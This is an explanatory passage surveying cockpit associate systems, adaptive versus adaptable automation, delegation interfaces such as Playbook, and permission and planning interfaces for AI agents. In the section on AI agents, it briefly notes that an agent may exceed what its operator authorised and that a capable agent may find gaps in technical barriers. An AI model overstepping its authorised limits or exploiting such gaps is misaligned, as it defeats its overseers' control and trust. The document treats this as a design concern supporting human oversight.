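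The project's demonstration included a contract for releasing chaff, with a default of level 5. In certain circumstances, such as when less than 30 per cent of the chaff remained, the level could drop, but only to 4, 2 or 0. The display showed which levels were available, and the pilot could look up what would trigger a change.

Taylor and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to pilots who could no longer fly safely. Disorientation contributed to about a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000, with 60 deaths. Since the late 1980s, researchers had considered a "safety net" that would take control from a pilot who lost consciousness or became disoriented, but a machine that overrides the pilot "proved hard to sell".

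Contracts offered an answer to this objection. If a disoriented pilot had not noticed the problem, the flight controls would move from level 1 to level 2, and a voice might tell the pilot to check the aircraft's attitude. If the pilot had noticed and was trying to recover, help with the recovery would move from level 2 to level 3. If the pilot had noticed but could not recover, help would move from level 3 to level 4, and the computer would fly the recovery unless the pilot revoked it.

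An unconscious pilot cannot revoke the computer's action, so at that point level 4 works exactly like level 5. The pilot's only consent is the agreement made before the flight. That is reasonable if the computer has correctly detected that the pilot is unconscious, but if it has mistaken a deliberate violent manoeuvre for a loss of consciousness, the pilot has to stop the computer in the middle of the manoeuvre.

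The project demonstrated its decision support for a sudden missile threat, but its plan for disorientation was based on analysis and a storyboard. Disorientation the pilot has not noticed would also be the hardest to detect from bodily signals, because the pilot is calm. Taylor and colleagues expected the computer to rely instead on signs that the aircraft was departing from its planned flight.

### When a company sets the limits

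Nobody else in the aircraft has to agree to a contract with one pilot. Honeywell faced a harder case when it began to adapt the associate idea to petrochemical plants. *Abnormal Situation Management in Petrochemical Plants* (Cochran, Miller and Bullemer, 1996) describes plans for AEGIS, a system to help staff deal with process disturbances that the normal controls could not handle. A consortium that included the seven largest American petrochemical companies was developing it in a $16.6 million programme.

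Cochran and colleagues compared AEGIS, which would serve 5 to 15 people, with a cockpit associate, which served one or two. For the cockpit, they wrote "pilot is in charge." The autonomy of AEGIS had to vary with the situation, company and supervisor policy, and the operator's preference.

This difference arises because the control-room operator in a plant rarely has all the information or all the controls. Colleagues on site confirm gauge readings, open valves and look for leaks. The operator may agree to let the machine close a valve, unaware that a technician is working beside it.

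AEGIS therefore needed rules for combining several people's limits. A cautious rule, for example, would be to apply the strictest limit. Suppose the company lets the machine close a certain valve at level 4 on the PACT scale, but the supervisor sets a limit of level 3 during maintenance. The machine then needs the operator's consent each time it closes the valve, even if the operator prefers level 4. The operator can still choose level 2 and close the valve by hand.

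Plants also differ from aircraft in how much time there is to decide. Some disturbances develop over hours or months, which leaves time to consult a supervisor, but others require a decision within seconds. The company has to make those decisions in advance, as a pilot does with flares. It would have to do this separately for each plant, because no two are alike.

AEGIS was still in development when Cochran and colleagues wrote, so their paper shows what the designers thought a plant required, but not how well the arrangement worked. It also shows that an instruction to be subordinate to "the operator" is incomplete when the operator has colleagues and an employer.

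### Adaptive and adaptable automation

PACT lets both the operator and the system change a level during flight, so it falls between the two sides of a long dispute. In adaptive automation, the system itself can change the division of tasks, while in adaptable automation only the operator can. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the autopilot as an example of adaptable automation, because the pilot can adjust its level of automation at any time.

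Adaptive systems need a trigger to change the division of tasks. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, list several: a critical event in the mission, a model's prediction of the operator's workload, measurements of the operator's performance or bodily state, or a combination of these. For example, a system might take over the sensor scan whenever an enemy vehicle appears and the copilot has missed two radio calls.

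The main argument for adaptive automation is that operators are least able to ask for help when they need it most. Choosing a new division of tasks adds to their work, and an overloaded copilot may not get round to it. In a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins describe automation that responds to high workload or poor performance as a promising remedy for some of the problems of highly automated systems. One such problem is that operators lose situation awareness, which is their knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will come next.

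Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that their experiments with people supervising several uncrewed vehicles supported adaptive automation. Johnson (2025) cites laboratory work in which adaptive automation and intermediate levels of automation improved performance over fully manual and fully automatic control. This comparison supports varying or limiting the automation, but it does not show that the machine should decide when to vary it, because neither baseline let the operator make the changes.

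Critics object that adaptive automation makes the whole system harder to predict. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this criticism to a 1994 paper by Charles Billings and David Woods. A copilot who reaches for the radio may find that the machine has just taken it over. Or the machine may hand the radio back without the copilot noticing, which leaves nobody listening. The operator has to keep track of who is doing what, in addition to the tasks themselves.

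A poorly chosen trigger can make this much worse. Suppose the machine takes over a task worth 25 points of workload whenever the copilot's workload is above 80, and returns it whenever the workload is below 80. When the workload is 85, the machine takes the task and the workload falls to 60. The machine then returns the task, which raises the workload to 85 again, so the machine takes it back.

Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using different workload thresholds for the machine to take the task and to return it. If the machine returns the task only when the copilot's workload falls below 50, the copilot will have less than 75 points after taking it back, safely under the limit. Miller and Dorneich include hysteresis among the design features that could help with automatic display changes. Hysteresis stops the rapid switching, but the copilot still has to notice each handover.

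Miller and Dorneich preferred arrangements in which the operator can vary the amount of automation. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue that adaptable automation can improve situation awareness, workload balance and overall performance.

The two positions are closer than their names suggest, because the forms of permission apply to changing the division as well as to the tasks. The machine could propose to take over the radio and wait for consent, or take it over unless the operator vetoes the change. In the Cognitive Cockpit, the machine could change levels on its own, but only within rules the pilot had accepted. The pilot then knows which changes are possible, though not exactly when they will happen. A pilot who may lose consciousness needs some arrangement of this sort, because purely adaptable automation would wait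 for a command that an unconscious pilot cannot give.

### Competence, workload and unpredictability

Miller and Parasuraman explain the dispute as a trade-off among three quantities. Competence is how well the person and machine together handle the situations they meet. Workload includes the effort the operator spends on managing the machine. Unpredictability is the extent to which the operator cannot tell what the machine will do. A machine can be unpredictable even if it follows fixed rules, because the operator may not know the rules or the data they apply to.

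If competence stays the same, reducing the operator's workload increases unpredictability. Suppose a search by several uncrewed aircraft requires 60 choices about routes, altitudes and sensor settings. At five seconds each, the operator would need five minutes to make them all. Making only the six most important choices would take 30 seconds, but the machine would make the other 54 and the operator would not know what they were. A simpler search with fewer choices would reduce both workload and unpredictability, but it might miss the target.

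Adaptive automation, in which the system changes the division of tasks, is less work for the operator but less predictable than adaptable automation, in which the operator makes the changes. The better choice depends on the situation, since saving a minute matters more to an operator in combat than to one planning tomorrow's flight.

Miller (2014) concludes in *Delegation and transparency* that, in most circumstances, an operator who followed everything the machine was doing, and why, would save no mental effort. Full transparency therefore does not remove the trade-off between understanding the machine and saving effort.

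Better design can let the operator give fewer instructions and still anticipate what the machine will do. If both know a standard search pattern, naming it settles most of the 54 remaining choices. Human teams routinely rely on shared patterns like this.

### Calling a play

Miller proposes Playbook, a way of delegating to machines that he modelled on a sports team. Delegation means handing over a goal or plan, with limits on how the subordinate carries it out. A coach can call a play by name because the players have already learned it. They use their own judgement within the play as the game develops.

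Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, applied the idea to one person or a few people controlling several uncrewed vehicles. The operator and the machine need a shared hierarchical task model so that the operator can delegate a whole mission or intervene in a small part of it.

An invented example shows how it works. An operator with three uncrewed aircraft wants to inspect a bridge:

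1. The operator calls the play "inspect a site" and names the bridge.
2. The operator adds constraints. The aircraft must stay south of the river and finish within ten minutes, and one must remain in reserve.
3. The machine looks up the play, chooses two aircraft and works out their routes, altitudes and camera angles within those limits.
4. If it finds a workable plan, it shows the plan for approval or starts at once, depending on what the operator has authorised. If it finds none, it reports which constraints conflict.
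5. During the flight, the operator can move one point on a route by hand, change a constraint or call a different play.

An operator in a hurry can stop after the first step and leave the rest to the machine, while one with more time or a stronger opinion can specify the plan in detail. The operator therefore decides each time how much work to do and how much uncertainty to accept.

Playbook also changes what a level of automation means. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller describes an ordinary level as a label for a range of broadly similar relationships between person and machine. In Miller and Parasuraman's approach, a level is a pattern of roles and permissions across the parts of a task. In the bridge example, the operator has fixed the area and the machine chooses the routes, and no single number has to describe both.

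Calling a play also tells the machine the operator's goal, so the machine relies less on estimating intent. However, the operator must take the time to call the play. Somebody must also have written a suitable play beforehand, so the method still requires building a task model. If no play fits the situation, the operator has to combine smaller ones or take manual control.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple form of Playbook with RoboFlag, a computer game in which two teams of simulated robots try to capture each other's flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could use automated plays, steer the robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

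The paper reports three experiments. In the first, the delegation interface helped people win more often and finish faster when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people performed best when they could mix plays with manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract a command could be and whether it could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but this advantage disappeared with eight robots.

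The last result fits the trade-off well, because choosing among several ways to command a robot takes attention, and the operator has less attention for each robot when there are twice as many. The experiments support giving operators a choice of how to delegate, at least up to a point. They do not show that adaptable automation works better than adaptive automation, because the operator did the delegating in every version.

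### Teammate or instrument

Delegation determines what the operator may tell the machine to do, but the operator can give a mistaken order. Researchers disagree about how the machine should respond to such an order, and they often frame the question as whether the machine is a teammate.

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues made an influential case for designing machines as team players in a 2004 article on ten challenges for automation. They based it on human teams, whose members agree, often without saying so, to pursue shared goals and help each other coordinate. Members tell each other when they can no longer do their part, and they renegotiate the goals when circumstances change. On this view, a machine that carries out an order despite having good evidence against it is a poor team player. But Klein and colleagues did not think any existing machine could enter into such an agreement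 as fully as a person does.

Shneiderman, who wants high automation together with high human control, rejects the comparison of computers to teammates. He prefers to think of them as powerful tools that extend what a person can do and leave that person clearly responsible for the result. Designers who imitate human partners may neglect what computers do differently from people, and users may credit the machine with judgement and responsibility it doesn't have.

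In the associate projects, Miller and Dorneich found that treating the associate as a single entity with knowledge and intentions helped developers connect its parts. Yet most projects avoided giving it a face or an obvious personality in the cockpit. An animated character can raise expectations that the software cannot meet, which could be disastrous in combat.

In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz take a position between these two. Their co-pilot converses with the user, has some agency in pursuing shared goals and can act as a backup, but it works under the direction of a human pilot, who assigns and withdraws its responsibilities. They acknowledge that machines are more accurate at some diagnostic and predictive tasks, but they still want a clear hierarchy with the person at the top, which shows who is accountable for the decision.

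A strict hierarchy can be dangerous. In 1977, two airliners collided on the runway at Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history, partly because junior crew members were reluctant to challenge the captain of the KLM aircraft. Airlines responded by training crews to speak up and captains to listen, but they did not let junior pilots overrule captains whenever they disagreed.

The same distinction makes the argument about machines much less contentious, because a machine associate can be allowed to object to an order without being allowed to refuse it. If the pilot orders a route that the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to complete, the machine can point this out and still fly the route once the pilot confirms it. If the action is irreversible, the designer might require the operator to read the objection before confirming. This delays the order but leaves the decision with the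 operator.

Researchers still disagree about whether machines should negotiate goals. Klein and colleagues wanted machines that could take part in revising a goal, whereas Shneiderman wants people to set the goals and machines to serve them. A machine's objections also take up the operator's attention. If a machine disputes every second order, the operator will learn to confirm without reading, so the machine needs a threshold for objecting, just as it needs one for offering help.

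### Permission for AI agents and uncrewed vehicles

AI coding agents have brought the older forms of permission used in associate systems to a wider public. An agent may need approval before it edits a file or runs a command. Users can usually approve certain actions in advance or for the rest of a session, and can forbid others. Many agents can also work in a read-only mode until the user accepts a plan. At the most permissive setting, the agent runs without asking and the user reviews the finished changes.

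Sellen and Horvitz recommend letting users choose how closely they supervise. They consider less detailed oversight suitable when users understand the system's behaviour well and little is at stake. A coding agent, for example, might work freely in a disposable copy of a project but need consent before anything reaches the working product. When a company sets limits that its employees cannot loosen, it uses the same arrangement that was planned for AEGIS.

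Permissions for coding agents are harder to write than a contract for releasing chaff, because a user can approve a command by name without knowing all its effects. A command called "run the tests" may start a script that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. Narrower permissions reduce this risk but produce more requests for approval, which brings back the trade-off between workload and unpredictability.

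An AI agent may also go beyond what its operator authorised, even when its instructions forbid it. A written instruction is therefore weaker than a technical barrier. An agent without the password to a database cannot change the data merely because it misunderstood what it was allowed to do. But barriers can have gaps, and a capable agent may find one the designer missed.

Weapon designers can divide permission by stage, as in the four-stage model from the previous section. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. It had relatively high automation for gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but low automation for carrying the decision out, so a person controlled the execution of each action. The three researchers expected people to keep the ability to override lethal systems, partly to prevent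 friendly fire and partly because commanders' goals change.

Pilots have begun to direct uncrewed combat aircraft from their own cockpits. In an American flight test in October 2025, the pilot of a single-seat F-22 fighter used a tablet to command a General Atomics MQ-20, an uncrewed jet. A pilot who is already flying one aircraft cannot continuously steer another, and so needs to hand over whole tasks or goals, as in Playbook, while keeping closer control of some decisions than of others.

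Research on an uncrewed naval vessel supports this mixture. *Designing by Degree* compares three ways of sharing the work. People delegate tasks throughout in the first and goals throughout in the second, while the third uses different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. Experts in the field judged that the mixed pattern best matched operational needs, regulations and the available technology. They did not measure how crews performed with the designs.

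## How the interface shows and corrects what the machine is doing

An operator can refuse or undo a change only after noticing it. A pilot who looks for the flight instruments and finds a weapons page has to work out whether the machine made a mistake or responded to something the pilot missed. The interface therefore has to show which goal the machine has inferred, what it is doing about it and what it will do next. But reading this takes attention, which the machine was supposed to save. The US Army wanted the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate to manage the crew's information without adding to their workload or reducing their situation awareness.

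### Two minutes in the cockpit

Each pilot in the helicopter had three main screens. The associate could choose what appeared on them, but only from pages and symbols the pilots had trained with. Miller explains that pilots would not have accepted a new interface generated for each situation, because standard formats let them carry their training from one cockpit to another.

In his two-minute scenario of the unexpected threat, the map at first covers a wide area and shows the route and the points the helicopter must pass. Once the drill for enemy contact is active, the screens generally change to a sensor page, the map and a flight page. Threat symbols replace the route markings on the map. They include outlines of the area the threat's weapons can reach and the area where the threat and the helicopter could see each other. The map also zooms in, because the crew now needs detailed terrain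 around the threat and along possible escape paths more than a wide view.

When the crew moves on to the attack, the system recommends a firing position and explains the choice in a pop-up window that shows scores on nine standard army criteria. The window is so large that in a fixed position it could cover the threats the crew is about to attack. The system therefore places the window where it hides as little needed information as possible while staying close to where the pilots expect that kind of window. If the window has to cover something, it covers the less important symbols. As the crew leaves the area, the navigation symbols and the wide view return.

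These changes save the pilots from searching through pages and adjusting the map by hand, but a change they miss can mislead them. Suppose one centimetre on the map represents 2 kilometres before a zoom and 500 metres after it. After the zoom, a threat drawn three centimetres from the helicopter is 1.5 kilometres away, but a pilot who has not noticed the zoom will read the distance as 6 kilometres.

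After the 1998 simulator trials, the developers set out to give the system finer control of the map and to make the position of windows more accurate and more predictable. Accuracy and predictability can conflict, because the position that hides the least varies with the situation, while pilots find a window fastest if it is always in the same place.

### Four buttons for the crew's intentions

The crew could check the system's inferences on four illuminated buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel. One showed the general mission context in words. The other three showed the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot could press the buttons to override an inferred task and enter the right one. Earlier associates gave the crew no direct way to view and correct the machine's estimate of their intent.

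The design came from observing how crews work. In a later chapter on human-machine etiquette, Miller recalls that the pilots spent nearly a third of their time coordinating, discussing their intentions and plans. A copilot who hears "I'm going round to the left" knows which way to look and can object. The associate had no way to display its own intentions or receive corrections when it misinterpreted the crew's, and the buttons provided a simple way to do both.

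One correction could also repair several displays at once. Suppose the crew is carrying out a planned attack, and the machine mistakes their manoeuvres for a reaction to a surprise threat. It may then display the wrong page, symbols and map scale. Without the buttons, the pilot would have to fix each of these by hand, and the machine might change them back. If the pilot corrects the task instead, the system recalculates the whole arrangement. This works only when the machine has misidentified the task. If it has identified the task correctly but zoomed in too far, the pilot still has to adjust the map.

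The buttons did not show the reason for an inference or the next display change, so a pilot had to learn from experience which changes followed from which task. But there were only four short labels, which a pilot could read at a glance.

According to Miller, this interface seems to have improved the joint performance of crew and machine, and acceptance even more. The 1998 trials cannot confirm this because they compared the whole associate with conventional equipment, not with an associate that lacked the buttons. Pilots rated the buttons as useful, although some complained of too little training with them.

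### What each safeguard costs

The pilots could also use a settings page to switch off individual display behaviours before or during a mission. This suits a pilot who dislikes automatic zooming, for example, but is less useful when a normally helpful behaviour goes wrong once. The finer safeguards that Miller and Dorneich suggested suit such cases better. They did not measure the drawbacks of these safeguards, so the drawbacks in the table are inferred from how each one works.

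| Safeguard | How it works | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The change waits for approval | Every change needs a decision, and good changes arrive late |
| Notice beforehand | The display announces a change before making it | The operator has to read each notice and has little time to object |
| Report afterwards | The display marks what has changed | The operator has to read the report and may already have acted on the wrong display |
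| Quick return | One action restores the previous display | Needed information may be missing until the operator notices |
| Delayed switching | The display changes only after the new situation has lasted a while | Good changes arrive late |
| Picture in picture | A small inset shows the previous screen or how the map has moved | The inset takes up screen space |

How often the machine is wrong determines whether authorisation or a quick return takes less of the pilot's time. Suppose the machine makes 20 display changes during part of a mission, and the pilot needs three seconds to approve or reject each one. Authorisation then takes 60 seconds, regardless of how many changes are wrong. With a quick return, the pilot doesn't approve changes but needs 11 seconds to notice and reverse each wrong one. That takes 22 seconds if two changes are wrong. If six are wrong, it takes 66 seconds, which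 is longer than authorisation.

A wrong change may hide a missile site for most of those 11 seconds, which is more harmful than the nuisance of approving a good change. A designer might therefore let the machine rearrange navigation symbols freely, with a quick way to undo the change, but require approval before it removes any threat from the map.

Delayed switching demands no attention from the pilot, and it keeps the system from rearranging the cockpit display when it briefly misreads the situation. But if the system waits five seconds before each of the 18 good changes, the pilot spends a total of 90 seconds with an outdated display. A five-second delay may be harmless in cruise but far too long when a missile is approaching.

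### Whether to give the machine a face

Once the machine takes part in the crew's conversation, it may seem natural to give it a face or a personality. Developers had found it useful to think of the associate as a single entity, and Miller and Dorneich thought this view perhaps helped users too. A character can encourage users to see the associate that way, and it gives them one place to look for the machine's messages and to direct their own.

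The argument against an animated face is that it takes up space and attention while conveying little about the task. Miller and Dorneich considered this especially harmful in augmented cognition systems, which mostly work in the background to help people take in information. An animated figure would probably distract the operator from that information. In a cockpit, it could also lead the operator to expect abilities that the software lacks.

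People still treat a machine socially when it has no face. Miller argues that people tend to apply habits learned with other people to any agent that is complex, partly independent and somewhat unpredictable. Designers should therefore expect operators to judge a machine's conduct, and should decide whether to encourage this. In 2000 he complained that many adaptive interfaces behaved like small children, interrupting people's work to show off what they could do. He included his own project, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, because pilots had found early versions far too ready to help.

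Microsoft's Clippy, the usual example used against animated characters, could have failed for more than one reason. Monadjemi and colleagues describe it as an inconvenience to most users because it offered help when they needed none. A plain text box that interrupted as often might have annoyed them too. The helicopter's four buttons listed the associate's task beside those of the pilot and copilot, which shows that a designer can give a system a place in the crew without giving it a face or a name.

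### Proposing one route or showing the limits

An interface can also influence the operator's decisions. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared two displays in a flight simulator in Delft. One proposed a single route, and the other showed the limits on possible routes. Eight helicopter pilots with very different amounts of experience had to fly by hand to a series of targets, avoid circular areas of bad weather, take the shortest safe path and predict whether their fuel would last.

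Each pilot used three displays. The basic display showed the helicopter, the targets, the weather and the direct distances. The advisory display added the shortest safe route its algorithm could find and the extra distance it required. The constraint-based display marked every safe turning point for a route with one turn, and the pilot chose one.

The constraint-based display showed how much distance each detour added by drawing ellipses around the direct path, with the helicopter at one focus and the target at the other. The distances from any point on an ellipse to its two foci add up to the same total, so turning anywhere on a given ellipse gives the same flight length. Turning on the first ellipse added one kilometre, turning on the second added two, and so on. For example, if the target is 10 kilometres away, a pilot can turn at a point 2.3 kilometres to the side of the halfway mark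 and fly only one kilometre further.

Both of the more advanced displays relied on an algorithm that searched only for routes with one turn. The researchers created two situations it could not handle. In one, the shortest path ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns, so the algorithm's route went around both areas instead. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared during the flight. The pilots could see it on the display, but the algorithm did not account for it, so the advisory display drew its route straight through it. Each pilot faced both situations once with each display.

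| Display | Pilots who used the gap | Pilots who took the shorter way round the new weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| Advisory, with one route | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| Constraint-based, with the limits | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

The advisory display added a route to everything on the basic display, and this addition made the pilots' choices worse. The difference was statistically significant for the gap, but not for the new weather after the researchers corrected for running several tests (p = 0.018, against a threshold of 0.01).

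No pilot followed the proposed route into bad weather. With the new weather, half of them extended the detour on the side the algorithm had suggested, although the other side was now shorter. Friesen and colleagues think the pilots still used the suggestion as a starting point even after they could see that it was wrong. Flying by hand may have left them little attention for planning a route from scratch.

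The fuel, workload, awareness and preference results cover only seven pilots because they exclude one who repeatedly pushed the controls to their physical limits, which made the simulated helicopter behave inconsistently. When the new weather appeared, three of the seven pilots wrongly predicted that they had enough fuel for the next leg when using the advisory display, compared with one using the constraint-based display and none using the basic one. These differences could be due to chance. On the course without new weather, pilots using the advisory display never overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the whole course, compared with four times in 14 predictions with the basic display and five with the constraint-based one. A proposed route can help when the situation is close to what its designers assumed.

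The pilots' ratings of their workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between displays. They liked the advisory display best, and still rated it highly after the new weather made its advice obviously wrong. The researchers had expected them to prefer the constraint-based display in that situation. Pilots' ratings of their own awareness have a weakness here, because a pilot who never notices the gap has no reason to report missing it.

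The experiment is stronger evidence against showing a single route than for showing the limits. The constraint-based display led to no better decisions than the basic one, and pilots, who had little time to practise, found it hard to learn and laborious to use. Because the researchers chose situations the algorithm could not handle, the results do not show how often an advisory display would mislead pilots in ordinary flying.

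### Interfaces for AI agents

An AI agent can give the user a written list of its intended steps before it starts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes an interface built around such a list. The user types in a task, such as booking a shuttle to work, and the agent replies with a plan. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes, and the agent starts only after the user accepts the plan. Correcting a misunderstanding at this point takes a moment, whereas the agent might otherwise work on the wrong task for minutes or hours.

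The plan has to be readable for the user and precise enough for the agent. A computer program could express more complicated plans, but most users could not check one. The plan is therefore a simple sequence of sentences that both the user and the agent work from.

While the agent works, the interface shows its progress through the plan and the web browser it is using. The user can pause the agent and take over the browser, for example to choose a different seat, then hand it back. The developers label each type of action by whether it needs the user's approval. Scrolling never needs approval and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button could be harmless or place an order, so a language model judges whether to ask the user.

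Twelve people tried the system for an hour, supervising three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices. Their average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 74.58 out of 100, but only 41.7 per cent agreed they would like to use the system often. Half of them thought that adding an item to a shopping basket should not need approval, while two preferred more approvals than necessary. Some found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had asked for the change themselves.

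Several participants wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one said that watching it all the time would defeat the purpose. But two struggled to work out what it had done when they came back to a task. Participants also did not always correct the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the answer anyway.

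The study did not measure whether these controls led to better results. Mozannar and colleagues tested that with a simulated user on 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations. The agent answered 30.3 per cent correctly alone and 51.9 per cent with help from the simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each question. This shows that the agent could use good advice, but real users seldom have such a plan. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of the tasks.

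Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to change a step the agent had already finished and rerun the task from there. Cocoa, a system for scientific researchers, allows this (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024). The researcher highlights a question in a project document, and the agent offers several plans. She picks one and can assign each step to the agent or herself. For example, she might have the agent search for papers, then remove the irrelevant ones and compare the rest herself. The agent can run straight through its steps or pause after each one. If she changes an early step so much that later ones no longer fit, the system proposes replacements.

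Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and an ordinary chat interface to the same underlying agent for another. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 against 3 on a five-point scale. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent 34 per cent of the session just inspecting the agent's output and 15 per cent working on it. With the chat interface, they spent 54 per cent just inspecting the output and 3 per cent asking for corrections.

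More time spent on corrections is not necessarily an improvement, and the similar usefulness ratings do not suggest that the results were better. Cocoa also differed from the chat interface in several ways, so the study cannot show which feature made it easier to steer. Feng and colleagues suggest comparing it with a chat interface that shows an editable plan before it starts work.

Users edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed in Cocoa, about a third. They may have left the others alone because the steps were good, or because people tend to work from whatever plan they see first, as the Delft pilots' attachment to a proposed route suggests. Offering several plans, as Cocoa does, might weaken this tendency, but the study did not test that.

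The division of work changed when seven of the participants used Cocoa in their own research for a week. In the laboratory, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. In their own research they kept more for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and the main ideas of a project. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and they did not trust the agent with that. A short trial can therefore poorly predict how much work people will hand over once they know the system.

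An editable plan still leaves out much of what affects the agent's behaviour. One participant could not tell whether Cocoa was using their other plans. It was, but nothing in the document showed this. Contextify, the 2026 prototype that displays a conversation as a map, addresses this by letting users see and switch off the material the model works from. Combining the two designs would let users correct both the agent's plan and the information behind it, but they would have a second display to manage.

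## Whether operator and machine do better together than apart

Every display and safeguard adds to the operator's work, so an associate has to improve results enough to justify the added work. A direct test is to give the same people similar tasks with and without it. Boeing did this for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in February and March 1998, and Miller reported what the pilots thought of it.

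### The 1998 simulator trial

Eight pilots flew in four fixed crews of two. Over two weeks, each pilot averaged about 14 hours of classroom training and 11 hours in the simulator. Each crew flew 14 part-mission scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes, which exercised particular functions, and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. In the full missions, the crews chose their own tactics, and people played the wingmen, the artillery and the operations centre, which could send new orders mid-flight.

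The crews flew half of each kind of mission with the associate and half without. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in both conditions. This made the test stricter, because a comparison with an older helicopter would have counted the benefits of better sensors as benefits of the associate. Crews flew two full missions in one condition and then two in the other, and the order varied between crews so that practice would not favour either condition.

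The pilots rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers six aspects of workload on scales up to 100. Their average score was 57 without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant difference.

| Aspect of workload | Without the associate | With the associate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 | Yes |
| Effort | 63 | 49 | Yes |
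| Physical demand | 54 | 40 | Yes |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 | Marginal |

Mental demand also fell significantly. The sixth aspect, the pilots' view of their own performance, did not change significantly. Yet in a separate questionnaire, they rated themselves more effective with the associate, by an average of over half a point on a five-point scale across four kinds of mission task. Miller suggests that in the workload questionnaire they judged themselves by what they should have achieved with the cockpit they had, so a better cockpit raised the standard. Another possible explanation is that the associate made the missions easier to fly without improving the results.

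Before the trial, the developers set a pass mark of 3.5 on a five-point scale for each of the four display functions, which chose pages, selected symbols, placed windows and adjusted the map. Three of the four passed. On average, pilots thought they had overridden or corrected these functions between "seldom" and "now and then", and had corrected the choice of symbols notably less often. They rated the displays as almost always predictable and as frequently giving the right information at the right time.

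Pilots also rated how well the system inferred their goals. On a scale where 4 meant "frequently" and 5 "always", they gave it 4.15 for recognising the enemy-contact drill when the crew was carrying it out. They gave it 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for wrongly activating the drill when the crew meant to continue past the threat. The simulated missions contained many threats, so the system had many chances to be right. On a mission with fewer threats, false alarms could make up a larger share of its activations.

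All eight pilots left every display function on throughout the full missions, although they could switch any of them off at any time. This is better evidence than their ratings because it records what they did. But a pilot who has spent two weeks learning a system to test it has a reason to leave it on, even if it is sometimes a nuisance.

The trial's most obvious weakness is its small number of pilots. The two members of a crew fly the same mission in the same helicopter, so the eight sets of ratings are closer to four independent ones. If the associate made no difference, and each crew was equally likely to report a lower or higher workload with it, all four would report a lower workload one time in sixteen. The pilots also knew when they were flying with the associate, which may have affected their ratings.

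The trial also covered only part of the design. It left out task allocation and limited intent estimation to one drill, so the lower workload came from the rest of the associate, including its planners and display management. Miller acknowledges that even the pilots found it hard to tell which part had helped.

### From ratings to flight tests

Miller's report left out the measurements of crew performance because Boeing was still analysing them. Benes and Robertson later presented the simulation results to a helicopter engineering conference in *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*. In 2006, Miller and Dorneich wrote that associate systems had been shown to improve human performance and reduce workload, and cited the 1999 report as their example. That report supports the claim about workload, but its only evidence on performance is the pilots' ratings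 of themselves.

The flight tests show that the system could operate in a real helicopter. Boeing (1998) planned six months of flights. Boeing (1999) announced more than 91 successful sorties during two months at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and more than 44 demonstration flights that July and August. Miller and Dorneich describe a twelve-month series, so the two months at Yuma were probably its most intensive part. Boeing's announcement gives no figures for workload, errors or mission results and does not define a successful sortie.

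The tests did impress the Army. Lopez reported in *Flight International* that it planned to install the system in Apaches it would rebuild under a later contract, and was considering it for a command version of the Black Hawk helicopter. Boeing also meant to use it in the ground station for an uncrewed combat aircraft. A plan to buy a system is a sign of confidence, but it reflects budgets and expectations as well as measured performance.

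### The German crew assistants and mission planner

The ten pilots who tried CAMA in the simulator had to deal with bad weather, crossing traffic, missile sites and changes of destination. Lenz and Onken report that the pilots thought CAMA increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival. They report no flights without CAMA, so the pilots were comparing it with how they imagined flying without it. Experienced transport pilots also flew with CAMA in a research aircraft in March 2000.

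A later German associate for helicopter crews leaves the crew alone while they are coping. When they are not, it first draws their attention to a neglected task. If they are overloaded, it simplifies the situation, and it takes over a task only if the crew cannot handle it and the risk is high. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, reviewed 45 of its interventions with the crews after simulated missions. Crews felt supported in 84 per cent of cases and found 87 per cent of the interventions useful. They thought the system had taken over too much in 11 per cent of cases and helped too little in 14 per cent.

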